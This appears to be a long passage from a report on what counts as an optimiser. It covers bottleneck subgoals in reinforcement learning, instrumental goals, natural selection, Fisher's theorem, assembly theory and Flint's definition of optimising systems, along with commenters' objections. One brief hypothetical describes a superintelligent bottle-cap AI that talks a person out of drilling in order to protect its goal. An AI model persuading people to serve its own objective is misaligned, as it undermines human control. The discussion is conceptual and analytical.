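Researchers in *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, which divides a long task into shorter ones, have tried to find subgoals automatically. They often look for *bottleneck states*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as states that many paths between different starting points and goals must pass through. The standard example is a doorway between two rooms. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* calls such states "natural subgoals", the phrase Filan used.

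*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives a formula that McGovern and Barto used in 2001 to find bottlenecks. It compares runs that reached the goal with runs that didn't. For each run, we calculate what fraction of its steps the program spent in state s. The score of s is then

DD(s) = (product of the fractions for successful runs) × (product of 1 minus the fraction for each failed run).

Suppose there are two successful runs and twenty failed ones, each with ten steps. The doorway appears once in each successful run and in none of the failed ones, so it scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. The starting point appears once in every run, so it scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.0012. A corner that only one of the successful runs visited scores 0.

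The comparison with Filan is loose, because the links in the liver's chain are not places that a program visits in turn. Still, suppose we treat a high income as the goal and compare lives that reach it with lives that don't. Many people without a high income have clean blood and good health, but fewer of them have a full-time job. The formula would therefore favour work, the link closest to the goal we chose.

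Stolle and Precup changed the method in 2002 so that it looks for states that recur across a family of tasks. On this approach, health is the best candidate for the intermediate goal that the liver serves. Someone might want to earn money, bring up children or become good at Go, and health matters for nearly all of these, whereas work matters for only some. The liver also cleans the blood and makes proteins and bile, which all contribute to health, much as paths from different parts of a room all lead to its door.

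That is a good reason for someone planning a life to aim at health, but a weaker reason to call health the liver's goal. The heart, lungs and kidneys would all have the same goal, so we would learn very little about what each organ does.

Another method uses *betweenness*, which measures how many of the shortest routes between other states pass through a given state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that selects a state if its betweenness is considerably higher than that of every other state within a certain number of steps. The researcher decides the number of steps and how much higher counts as "considerably".

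The result can also depend on how finely we divide the chain. If the chain is liver, clean blood, health, work and income, health lies between four pairs of other links, and clean blood and work between three pairs each, so health is the liver's most natural subgoal. If we add two links between health and work, getting up in the morning and travelling to the office, health lies between eight pairs and getting up between nine, so getting up becomes the most natural subgoal. Doorways avoid this problem because the walls make them bottlenecks. In a single chain every link is a bottleneck, so being in the middle doesn't make a link a more natural subgoal than the others.

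### Goals that leave room for other goals

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) suggest in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* that means and ends differ in kind. They imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he doesn't care what happens to the oven. But if he runs out of cocoa powder and goes to buy some, he still needs the oven, the eggs and the milk. Getting cocoa therefore comes with implicit constraints, because he mustn't make the other steps towards the cake much harder.

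The chef faces more constraints if the same cake is an order in a restaurant and he cares only about the restaurant's success. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting any ingredients or breaking any tools. He also puts the eggs back where the other chefs expect to find them. One commenter objected that the chefs would cooperate because they share an end, so we don't need a special kind of goal to explain their cooperation. This objection affects the need to be predictable more than the need to preserve ingredients and tools, which applies even to a cook working alone.

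The liver seems to work within similar limits. If a surgeon removes part of a healthy liver, the rest grows until the organ is about its original size and then stops. A liver that kept growing might clear toxins faster, but it would crowd the other organs and use food they need. We would expect this if clearing toxins is a means to something else.

Wentworth and Lorell have not yet turned the idea into a definition. They propose breaking each problem in a class of optimisation problems into parts and writing out the constraints on each part, hoping that the same patterns will appear in many classes. Even a successful definition might not identify which further goal the liver's work serves, because a body would need its liver to stop growing at much the same size whether it existed for the sake of health, income or children.

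## Are natural selection and geological processes optimisers?

Filan's liver is the product of an optimiser for leaving descendants only if natural selection is an optimiser, which this report has so far assumed. The case that it is one rests partly on its results. Livers, eyes and wings are extremely unlikely arrangements of matter, so they score many bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky agrees with creationists that shaking a box of atoms would not produce a rabbit, but points out that natural selection works differently. Mutations arise by chance, but whether they last depends on how they affect the organisms that carry them. Helpful mutations therefore accumulate, and over a few billion years this process produced rabbits.

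Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards, because he measures intelligence by how efficiently a process optimises. Evolution has needed billions of years and a global ecosystem of millions of species. Human engineers use far less time and material, although they can't yet build a butterfly.

Hubinger and colleagues also treat evolution as an optimiser, but it doesn't clearly meet their definition. They require an optimiser to search for things that score well on an objective function *explicitly represented* inside it. A program that trains a neural network does this, because it calculates a score for the network. In natural selection, if one rabbit leaves eight young and another leaves two, the first rabbit's genes become more common without anything calculating a score. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that evolution selects for genetic fitness "to a first approximation", which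 fits their warning that they are offering an analogy.

Natural selection can't look ahead. If two mutations are useful together but harmful separately, the first will usually die out before the second arrives. This can't disqualify it as an optimiser, because gradient descent doesn't look ahead either and uses only the slope at the current guess. A more serious difficulty is that natural selection, unlike gradient descent, may not have a fixed function to optimise.

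### How selection can lower average fitness

Natural selection can lower the average *fitness* of a population, which is the obvious candidate for what it optimises. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it leaves. In one hypothetical population, each animal meets one other at random and either shares the available food (cooperates) or tries to take it all (defects). Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Offspring behave as their parents did.

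Let p be the share of defectors. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 1 − p, so it leaves 3(1 − p) offspring on average. A defector leaves 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p. The average for the whole population is

(1 − p) × 3(1 − p) + p × (5 − 4p) = 3 − p − p².

| Share of defectors | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
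| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

Whatever p is, a defector leaves 2 − p more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors always spread. If they start as 1% of the population, they make up about three quarters of it ten generations later, and the average number of offspring has fallen from nearly 3 to about 1.7. It ends at 1, the lowest value it can have. Selection alone causes this fall, since nothing outside the population has changed.

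In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch reviews many models in which natural selection does not reliably raise average fitness. Average fitness reliably rises in the simplest models, which have a single gene, random mating, differences in survival only, and no effect of one animal's genes on another's success. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, the rise is no longer guaranteed. In 1964 Moran constructed a model with two genes in which average fitness falls even though no animal's fitness depends on how common its genes are. This happens because offspring receive new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent can harm a child with different genes.

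Selection among the defectors still raises the number of defectors, but in other cases no quantity rises throughout. Suppose that A, B and C are *alleles*, variants of the same gene, and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a population of Cs, B takes over, then A, and then C again. No score can rise at every step, because C would need a higher score at the end than at the beginning. Yudkowsky concludes that we can't interpret such a system as optimising while it goes round the cycle.

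A reader of his post objected that cycles can be sensible. A prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours will not choose the same thing each time. But by the end of each round the prisoner has eaten, drunk and read, and a ranking that counts these gains has no cycle. The population of alleles returns to its earlier state without gaining anything.

### Fisher's theorem

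R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) seems to contradict all this. It states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the *additive genetic variance* in fitness, roughly the variation in fitness due to the separate average effects of genes. A variance can't be negative, so it seems that average fitness can never fall.

George Price showed in 1972 how to reconcile the theorem with the counterexamples. On his reading, it covers only part of the change in average fitness. We let the genes become more or less common, as they really do, but pretend that each gene's effect on fitness stays what it was at the start. For populations with separate generations, Birch gives the theorem as

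partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance ÷ average fitness.

We can check this when defectors are half the population. Cooperators leave 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the average is 2.25 and the variance is 0.75², or 0.5625. According to the theorem, the partial change should be 0.5625 ÷ 2.25 = 0.25. In the next generation, two thirds of the animals are defectors. If both types still left as many offspring as before, the average would be 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 3 = 2.5, which is 0.25 higher. But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, so cooperators leave only 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, and the actual average falls to about 1.89.

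Fisher attributed the rest of the change to the environment, in which he included the other genes in the population as well as an animal's surroundings. Some biologists therefore regard the partial change as the part due to natural selection. Birch disagrees, because selection made the defectors more common and so changed how each behaviour affected fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the partial change is what selection would do in a constant environment. Birch answers that in cases like this one selection can't act without changing the environment in Fisher's sense, so Okasha's suggestion means only that average fitness rises unless something interferes.

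The zoologist Alan Grafen, who is much more sympathetic to Fisher, explains in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002) that the quantity that rises between one generation and the next may differ from the quantity that rises after that. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any single characteristic improves for more than one generation. In the example, the first improvement of 0.25 assumes that the behaviours are worth 1.5 and 3, and the next assumes that they are worth 1 and 2.33. This is like rewriting the objective function after every step of gradient descent. Grafen still thinks the partial change is the part that matters for explaining good design, because he sees environmental change as essentially unconstructive.

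### Maximising organisms and maximising processes

Paternotte (2020) distinguishes the question of whether natural selection tends to maximise something from the question of whether it produces individuals who act as if *they* were maximising something. The answers can differ. Once every animal in a population defects rather than cooperates, each is doing as well as it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator would leave no offspring, yet average fitness is at its minimum.

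Grafen's project concerns individuals. Ecologists routinely predict how an animal will behave by asking what would maximise its fitness, and he wanted to justify this method mathematically. He combined a general equation for how gene frequencies change with an *optimisation programme*, a set of possible traits and a quantity to maximise by choosing among them, and proved links between the two. For example, if every individual already has the best possible trait, then there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no other trait in the set would do better, and the converse also holds.

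The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that all individuals face the same problem, and that none affects another's success, so they do not cover the defectors. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour by replacing fitness with *inclusive fitness*, which also counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Birch notes that the work is still largely unfinished for cases in which a trait's value depends on how common it is. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that anything closely related to fitness is maximised in those cases.

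Even where the assumptions hold, a population can leave the optimum. Birch adapts an example from Grafen's own discussion in which animals with one copy of gene A and one of gene B have the best possible trait, and the whole population starts with this combination. If they mate at random, a quarter of their offspring get two As, a quarter get two Bs, and only half have the best trait. Sickle-cell anaemia has the same structure. People with one copy of the gene resist malaria and those with two copies fall ill, so the population settles at a mixture in which many people don't have the fittest combination. Grafen's links remain true in these cases, but they don't show that selection takes a population to the optimum or keeps it there.

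In a later overview, *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen writes that concepts such as gradient functions do not capture what biologists mean by fitness maximisation. He defends the idea that organisms look designed to maximise fitness, which can be true even if there is no hill that the population climbs.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha is more sceptical about the process. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks we can often justify treating an organism as an agent with goals, as when we say that a cactus has spines to protect itself, but that treating natural selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so we need evidence to tell whether a given trait is well adapted. In reply, Gardner (2019) points out that biologists can look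 for optimal traits without believing that any trait is perfect, though they must specify the agent and its goal.

Birch similarly recommends finding conditions under which selection maximises fitness and showing that they held when a particular trait evolved, rather than looking for something that selection always maximises. These conditions probably held fairly well for the liver. An animal still benefits from clearing ammonia from its blood when its neighbours do so too, so an improvement in one generation was usually still an improvement in the next. Assuming that the conditions held is much riskier for traits that animals use against one another, such as the defectors' greed.

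### Rivers, rocks and sorting

Geologists also speak of selection. Phillips, in *Natural Selection*, a University of Kentucky page about the environmental sciences, describes two kinds in landscapes. In *gradient selection*, water reinforces the most efficient routes downhill. Rain on a bare slope runs down many shallow grooves. A slightly deeper groove carries more water, which deepens it further and draws in still more. Diffuse flows thus turn into channels, and channels join into networks. In *resistance selection*, hard features outlast soft ones. A layer of hard rock remains as a ridge after the softer rock around it has worn away, and weathering leaves resistant minerals in the soil.

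If resistance selection is selection in Darwin's sense, the earth's crust might contain optimisers after all. The usual objection is that resistance selection only *sorts* things, changing the proportions of what already exists. Suppose that 10% of the grains in a rock are hard and the rest soft, and that half of the remaining soft grains and 1% of the remaining hard ones are destroyed each century. After five centuries, about 77% of the surviving grains are hard. The average grain is therefore much harder than before, but no grain is harder than it was at the start.

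*Cumulative selection* also changes what exists. The survivors make copies of themselves that inherit the helpful features and vary slightly, and the next round selects among those copies. If the sea grinds away every pebble on a beach except the toughest of a million, the result scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which is the most that sorting a million pebbles can achieve. Suppose each generation of some organism keeps the better half of its variants. In the ideal case this adds one bit per generation, so after 100 generations the result scores 100 bits, which random trials would match about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Real populations fall well short of this rate, since new mutations are mostly harmful and useless genes spread alongside good ones, but they have had far more than 100 generations.

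The distinction explains why the sea makes smooth pebbles and evolution makes livers, but it is less useful for deciding what counts as an optimiser. Natural selection needs copies because individual organisms die, but gradient descent has only one set of weights, which it changes a little at a time, and the square-root program from the beginning has a single number. If an optimiser had to have offspring that inherit its improvements, neither gradient descent nor the square-root program would qualify. We should therefore require only that the process keep its gains and build on them.

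A river also builds on its own earlier results. Each flood starts from the bed that earlier floods cut, and cuts it a little further towards an efficient route. The channel doesn't have to reproduce for this to happen, just as a network doesn't have to reproduce during training. If building on earlier results is the test, water deepening its own channel counts as an optimiser, as gradient descent does, while hard rock outlasting soft rock is only sorting. That test seems too broad, unless we are willing to count any process that has a one-way tendency and builds on its own results.

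Yudkowsky's requirement that there be no better mechanical description may exclude gradient descent as well as rivers. Saying that water goes downhill and wears away what it touches arguably describes a river better than talk of an efficient route, but gradient descent also simply follows a slope. A river may also settle into much the same network from many different starting surfaces, as some optimisers settle on the same answer from many first guesses. We can therefore use the difference between sorting and accumulating to judge how much a process can achieve, but only sometimes to judge whether it optimises.

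Inheritance does not guarantee improvement either. The animals in the earlier example inherit their behaviour perfectly, and selection acts on them in every generation. But once defectors have taken over, each animal leaves only one offspring, about a third as many as each of the original cooperators left.

### Selection for function

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose a new law of nature that would cover living things, minerals and stars. In each case, they argue, many components can combine in a vast number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and the combinations that perform some function are more likely to last. Stars begin mainly as hydrogen and helium, and have produced more than 100 elements. The oldest minerals were of about 20 kinds, and the Earth now has more than 5,900.

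They measure the results by *functional information*,

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible combinations that perform the function at least as well as the one in question. Take strings of ten RNA units, each of which can be any of four types. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, such strings. If only 16 of them speed up a certain reaction by at least a given amount, each scores at least 16 bits for that reaction. This is Yudkowsky's measure with a function in place of a preference and every combination equally likely. The proposed law states that functional information will rise if many different combinations undergo selection for some function.

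The answer depends on what counts as a function. Wong and colleagues count lasting as a function for minerals and atomic nuclei. This is close to the objective at which every brick succeeds, although a mineral can fail by dissolving. One reason they give for a rise in functional information is that minerals must resist change for longer as time passes. Oddly, this means that a crystal that sits in a rock for another billion years gains functional information without changing, because fewer possible crystals would have lasted that long. Williams would have called lasting an effect of the crystal's structure, not a function.

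Wong and colleagues have a better case when they point out that new minerals often form through changes to earlier ones, so some can appear only after a previous stage. This is more than sorting, but unlike a resistant insect, a long-lasting mineral does not pass on whatever made it last. Earlier minerals supply the materials and conditions for later ones. Wong and colleagues report that biologists have been the most vocal critics of the idea that minerals evolve, and reply that Darwin's theory describes only one example of a more general process.

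The law also has difficulties with living things. In the example of the defectors, selection acts on the number of offspring throughout, yet that number falls. Wong and colleagues could say that the selected function is doing better than one's neighbours, but then functional information can rise without anything working better in the ordinary sense. They also admit that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most complex systems, because this requires knowing how well every possible combination would perform. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* adopts the idea but warns that the word "function" may mislead.

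### Counting construction steps

Sharma, Cronin and colleagues claim in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (2023) that assembly theory can detect the products of selection with a measurement people can make in practice, even without knowing what the products are for. The theory relies on the *assembly index*, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object if we can reuse any part we have already built. The word BANANA has an index of 4. We join N and A to get NA, two NAs to get NANA, B and A to get BA, and finally BA and NANA to get BANANA. Adding the letters one at a time would take 5 steps.

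A complicated object could form once by luck, so the theory also counts copies. Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, give the formula

A = Σ e^a × (n − 1) / N,

where a is the assembly index of each type of object, n the number of copies of it and N the total number of objects in the sample. An object that occurs only once adds nothing, because n − 1 is then zero. If a sample of 100 objects contains five copies of something with an index of 5, these add about 5.9 to the total. Five copies of something with an index of 10 add about 881. The idea is that chance might produce one very complicated object, but only a process that favours it will produce many.

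For molecules, the steps join chemical bonds. *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence* (2026) gives an index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, both building blocks of proteins, and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells. Walker and colleagues report that in laboratory tests, organic molecules with an index above about 15 appeared only in samples from life or technology. A lower index does not rule out a living source, since living things make tryptophan. The test also detects products rather than optimisers. ATP does not search for anything, and its index does not reveal what selected it or for what effect. Polymers, the long repetitive molecules that make up plastics, fall outside the theory's conventions, so the test does not apply to the material of Filan's bottle cap.

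Geologists soon looked for exceptions. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) calculated the index for clusters of metal or silicon atoms bonded to oxygen. They believe these clusters form in water without life and then become parts of crystals. They used two published counting methods. The simpler one, on which the threshold of 15 was based, usually gives a higher number than the exact one.

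| Mineral containing the cluster | Index, simpler method | Index, exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Calcite | 3 | 2 |
| Fluor-uvite (a tourmaline) | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Four of these clusters pass 15 by the simpler method. Hazen and colleagues estimate that the equivalent threshold for the exact method is probably 13 or 14, which leaves vanarsite below it and paddlewheelite on the border. The objection therefore rests mainly on two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite. But two clear exceptions would refute the claim that nothing above the threshold can form without life.

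Walker and colleagues replied that they had never made such a general claim. The threshold of 15 came from experiments on organic molecules with a particular type of bond, and they expect other materials to have different thresholds. They also objected that Hazen's team had calculated the indices from crystal structures rather than measuring them. They argued that in water, such clusters pair with other charged particles in so many ways that nobody could count identical copies.

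Hazen's team answered in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* that the clusters do occur abundantly in solution as separate units, and that assembly theorists calculate indices in their own papers. The team had used the theorists' own calculator, with tutoring from two of the people who later criticised it. The team's complaint about calculation seems fair. Whether the water contains many identical copies of the clusters matters more, because without copies they would not count against the theory. Chemists could settle this by experiment.

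If Walker and colleagues are right, the theory escapes the counterexamples but has no measured threshold for rocks, and later work has not supplied one. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) derives a limit from the amount of material available. Without selection, the expected number of copies shrinks as the number of steps grows, until it falls below one. The paper leaves the exact limit, and how it varies between materials, to future research. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) likewise holds that each kind of material needs its own set of parts and joining rules.

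A high score also might not be evidence of selection. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the theory does not explain selection at all, and suggests that many copies of a complicated object may only indicate constraints or biases in the process that generated them. Such biases are common in chemistry, because some bonds form easily and others hardly ever do. This is why a salt solution can produce enormous numbers of identical units without keeping the better ones and building on them. So even with a reliable threshold, researchers would need independent evidence that the bias came from selection, and to find it they would have to study the process that made the objects as well as the objects themselves.

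## Can an optimiser be recognised by how it responds to change?

Chemists can't tell from a finished mineral cluster whether selection produced it, so they have to study the process that made it. One way to do that is to interfere with the process and watch what happens. We can push a ball off course and see whether it still ends up in the same place. We can also give a robot a new destination, or reverse what a switch does, and see whether the behaviour adapts. Each of these experiments corresponds to a different definition of an optimiser.

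### Getting back on course

*The ground of optimization* begins with a program that finds the square root of two. While the program runs, Flint uses a debugger, a tool for inspecting and altering running programs, to overwrite its current guess. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. This one starts correcting it at the next step and, given enough time, reaches the same final answer to the last digit.

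Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, its *basin of attraction*, to a smaller *target set*, even when disturbed along the way. Yudkowsky instead considers how improbable the final state is.

He puts every number that the computer can store into the program's basin, which is too generous. With a step size of 0.001, each step multiplies the guess x by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2), so we can work out what happens to different guesses:

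| New guess | What the program does next |
|---|---|
| 3 | Returns to √2 |
| −1 | Settles at −√2 |
| 0 | Stops at once, because the slope there is zero |
| 20 | Jumps to about −11.8, then settles at −√2 |
| 30 | Jumps to about −78, then to about 1,800, and never recovers |

The objective function gives −√2 the same score as √2, so the target set has two members. The other failures are consistent with the definition, since Flint stresses that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer reaches its target. But they show that we have to find that edge, even for a few lines of code.

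His next system is a group of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. But if someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no builders are left and no house appears.

A ball in a valley also qualifies as an optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if we nudge it on the way. It withstands few other disturbances. A barrier would stop it, and so would turning it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The system then withstands more kinds of disturbance, so Flint regards it as a stronger optimising system. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with the lone ball near the weak end.

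Billiard balls in motion are supposed to fall outside the definition, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back. However, a commenter pointed out that the billiard table has a target set if we choose "all the balls are still", which happens wherever the balls start. Flint agreed that the table then qualifies, just as the ball in the valley does. Whether something is an optimising system can therefore depend on which features of its final state we choose as the target.

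Flint describes optimising systems by three properties:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if we move it to another street, but perhaps not if we alter a few critical bits in its computer.
- **Duality** is how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part that it acts on. We can easily separate a robot from the vase it is moving. With a growing tree there is no such division, because the DNA, the cells and the leaves all depend on one another.
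- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target while leaving it just as effective. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase to another table. No comparable change sends the ball to another part of the valley, and to change the shape of a tree's leaves we would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once.

One commenter hoped to use duality to locate the optimiser as the part of a system that breaks easily while the rest can take a lot of disturbance. He then gave a capable AI as a counterexample, because its builders will want it to keep working when a server fails or a hard drive corrupts some data. A well-built optimiser may therefore be as robust as whatever it acts on.

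### The cap and the liver again

Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle of water is not an optimising system. First, the basin and the target set both consist of the states in which the water is inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Second, if we put one water molecule outside the bottle, the cap does not bring it back. He regards the second reason as a restatement of the first, because if the cap did retrieve stray molecules, the basin would be larger than the target set.

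This seems right for the water, but a critic noticed that the cap does return to its shape if we squeeze it slightly. So the cap is an optimising system whose target is the cap's shape, and the definition excludes it only because we asked about the water.

Flint treats Filan and the economy he works in as a single system that optimises for a high bank balance, since Filan can get round many obstacles to earning money. That system needs Filan's liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He would stop asking which things are optimisers and ask only which whole systems are optimising.

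Flint's answer avoids saying that the liver optimises income, but it also gives up part of what Filan wanted. A programmer worried about a controller already knows that the controller and its surroundings may be moving towards some outcome together, and wants to know whether the controller is responsible. We can also draw a tighter boundary around just the liver and the blood that passes through it. In this smaller system, a rise in ammonia sets off reactions that bring the level back down, which fits Flint's definition. Filan can accept this, because he objects only to income as the liver's goal.

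To assess parts again, another commenter defined a task as an environment together with a target set. He proposed that an object *solves* the task if adding it makes the environment an optimising system for that target. A bottle cap doesn't solve the task of keeping water in, because the capped bottle still isn't an optimising system. But a liver solves the task of making Filan rich, because without one he would soon die instead of pursuing money despite many obstacles. This is a new form of the counterfactual test, and it overstates the liver's role for the same reason.

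The commenter noticed a similar fault, which is that accounting software would count as an optimiser of correct accounts, since the software and an accountant together will correct most errors. He suggested requiring that the system still reach its target when the people in it behave differently. This would also stop Filan's liver from counting as an optimiser of his bank balance, because the liver does nothing to restore the balance if he quits his job. It would still count as an optimiser of his blood, which it adjusts when he changes his diet. Unfortunately, the requirement also seems to exclude a route planner, which can't get a driver to the airport if the driver ignores its directions.

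### How large is a target?

The definition depends on the target set being smaller than the basin, and critics asked how to measure the target set's size. Heat in a metal bar spreads until the temperature is the same throughout, wherever it starts. The bar can also lose a small piece and still conduct, whereas losing a small piece could disable the computer that runs an AI. The bar would be the better optimiser if judged by robustness to this kind of damage.

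Flint argues that similar cases, such as a hot rock cooling in the air, involve hardly any optimisation. He counts the microscopic arrangements of the particles, and nearly all of these have an even temperature, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. For the same reason, he denies that a decaying leaf is optimising for decay and describes the universe as a whole as at most an extremely weak optimising system.

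The commenter who raised the metal bar had anticipated this reply. He argued that we normally care about temperatures, not individual particles, and that an even temperature is one pattern among very many. The proportion of states that are roughly even depends on how we count them. Suppose a bar holds 100 packets of energy, each in either the left or the right half, and call a state roughly even if 40 to 60 packets are on the left. If we count only how many packets are in each half, 21 of the 101 possible states are roughly even, or about 21%. The proportion rises to about 96% if we count which packet is where, as Flint does.

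Flint's own examples pose a problem if each microscopic arrangement counts as a separate state. When the ball comes to rest, its energy has turned into heat. That energy can move the ball in only a few ways but can jiggle the particles of the ball and the ground in an enormous number of ways, so the ball ends up in the larger set of states. Another critic imagined a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil and air. The mushroom looks like an optimising system if a tree does, yet the total disorder in the box increases as it grows. He concluded that no closed physical system ever moves into a smaller set of microscopic states.

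Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, or considering a system only up to a certain time. These changes answer the objection that every system eventually runs down, but they don't settle which states to count. If we count microscopic arrangements, the ball and perhaps the tree no longer qualify as optimising systems, while the metal bar qualifies if we count the features we care about.

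We can also enlarge the basin without changing anything important. Suppose we add 100 switches to the square-root program, and the program turns all of them off at every step. The switches can start in any of 2¹⁰⁰ positions, so the basin is now 2¹⁰⁰ times larger, while the target set is the same size. The program now seems to be a much more powerful optimiser, although it finds √2 exactly as before. The commenter who raised this problem of dummy dimensions proposed choosing the simplest description of the system.

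He doubted that this would fully solve the problem, because what counts as simple depends on the observer. *Kolmogorov complexity* measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and switching programming languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount. He wanted a similar guarantee for optimisation but thought it might be impossible.

### Solving in one step, and keeping things as they are

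Other systems seem to optimise without moving towards a target. We can find the lowest value of (x² − 2)² by writing down its slope, 4x(x² − 2), setting it to zero and solving for x, which gives √2 among the answers. A program that does this doesn't start with a guess and improve it. If we overwrite one of its intermediate results, it returns the wrong answer. One commenter thought that such a program was clearly an optimiser, and objected that Flint had brought in time where it didn't belong, since time isn't part of the problem "find the x with the lowest score".

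Someone replied that even this program passes through a series of states as it runs, but Flint's definition also requires the program to recover from interference on the way. A better reply might be that direct solvers often contain a method that does recover. For example, a computer using the quadratic formula has to calculate a square root, and it may do so by improving a guess. The original objector had already pointed out that the inner method solves a smaller problem than the one we set, so a system could contain optimisers in Flint's sense and still reach its overall answer in some other way. He suggested that much reasoning works like this, so making an AI's inner optimisers safe might not make the whole AI safe.

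A goal of keeping things as they are causes a different problem. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible. The target set and the basin are both that one position, because the AI has no reason to put a piece back once it has moved. The AI therefore doesn't count as an optimiser, for both of the reasons that Flint gives for excluding the bottle cap. The commenter wanted to allow target sets as large as their basins, but this would admit the cap too.

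The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a superintelligent bottle cap. Suppose one bottle has an ordinary plastic cap, and another has a cap containing an AI far cleverer than any person, whose only goal is to keep the water in. On a quiet shelf, both caps sit still and both bottles stay full. If someone approaches with a drill, the plastic cap still does nothing, while the AI might talk the person out of drilling or call for help. The plastic cap can withstand some threats too, such as a gentle knock, so the two caps differ in the range of threats they can deal with. To tell them apart by disturbing them, we have to think of a threat to the water that the plastic cap can't withstand.

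Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to speed up at any speed. Flint noticed the same thing about Filan's bank balance, which has no upper limit, and described it as a continuous gradient. Several commenters suggested replacing target sets with a utility function. Dovetail, Altair's research group, instead uses his idea of movement up an ordering. It reserves the word "optimiser" for a region of the system to which we can attribute this movement, and lists robustness and retargetability as measures that apply only when there is such a region.

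### Are all these systems optimisers?

A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that he had essentially redefined an *attractor*, a standard term for a set of states that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. Flint acknowledges the connection. The reviewer added that the phrase about disturbances is redundant, since a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will move towards the target anyway.

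Attractors are common. Bread in an unattended toaster ends up burnt however we arrange it, a rocket with its engine on ends up without fuel, and two chemicals that react completely end up as a third. The critic who collected these cases also mentioned an animal starving in a place with no food. Whatever its starting weight, it moves towards having no body fat, so it qualifies as an optimising system for thinness even while it is desperately looking for food. This case seems to me the most damaging because the animal, unlike the toaster, has a goal, and that goal is the opposite of the one the definition implies.

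*Defining optimization* accepts that attractors are optimisers and treats them as the boring cases. It suggests that people are interested in optimisation when it is surprising or impressive, and that "agent" is a better word for those systems. This position is consistent and doesn't require a boundary between the ball and the robot. But it turns Filan's question into one about agents. If a ball in a valley is an optimiser, a programmer who learns that a controller contains an optimiser has learned very little and now needs a test for agents.

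The reviewer proposed that an agent optimises *and learns*, meaning that it can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, he argued, a study of the risks from optimisation would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimises for heat. Both need quite different remedies from the dangers posed by AI. He also asked for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, since the essay's example is a tree.

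### Giving it another goal

In 2021 the critic who collected the toaster and rocket examples proposed a narrower definition based on retargetability. Under this definition, an optimiser scores unusually well on some objective function, and for each of a very wide variety of other objectives, a short, concrete change would turn it into something that scores unusually well on that objective. "Short" means much shorter than describing a system for the new objective from scratch.

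Suppose it takes 100,000 bits to describe a route planner from scratch. If we already have one that plans routes to the airport, describing how to change its destination to the station might take 40 bits. Now suppose we have a toaster and want a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. Almost nothing in the toaster helps, so describing the changes takes about as long as describing the new machine. The short description "a toaster, except that it makes as many paperclips as possible" isn't concrete, because it doesn't explain how to build the machine.

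The author counted people as optimisers because a change in what they care about would redirect their abilities. He also counted evolution, because if we changed which traits helped animals reproduce, they would evolve in another direction. This test doesn't require evolution to raise average fitness, so it avoids the problem with the defectors.

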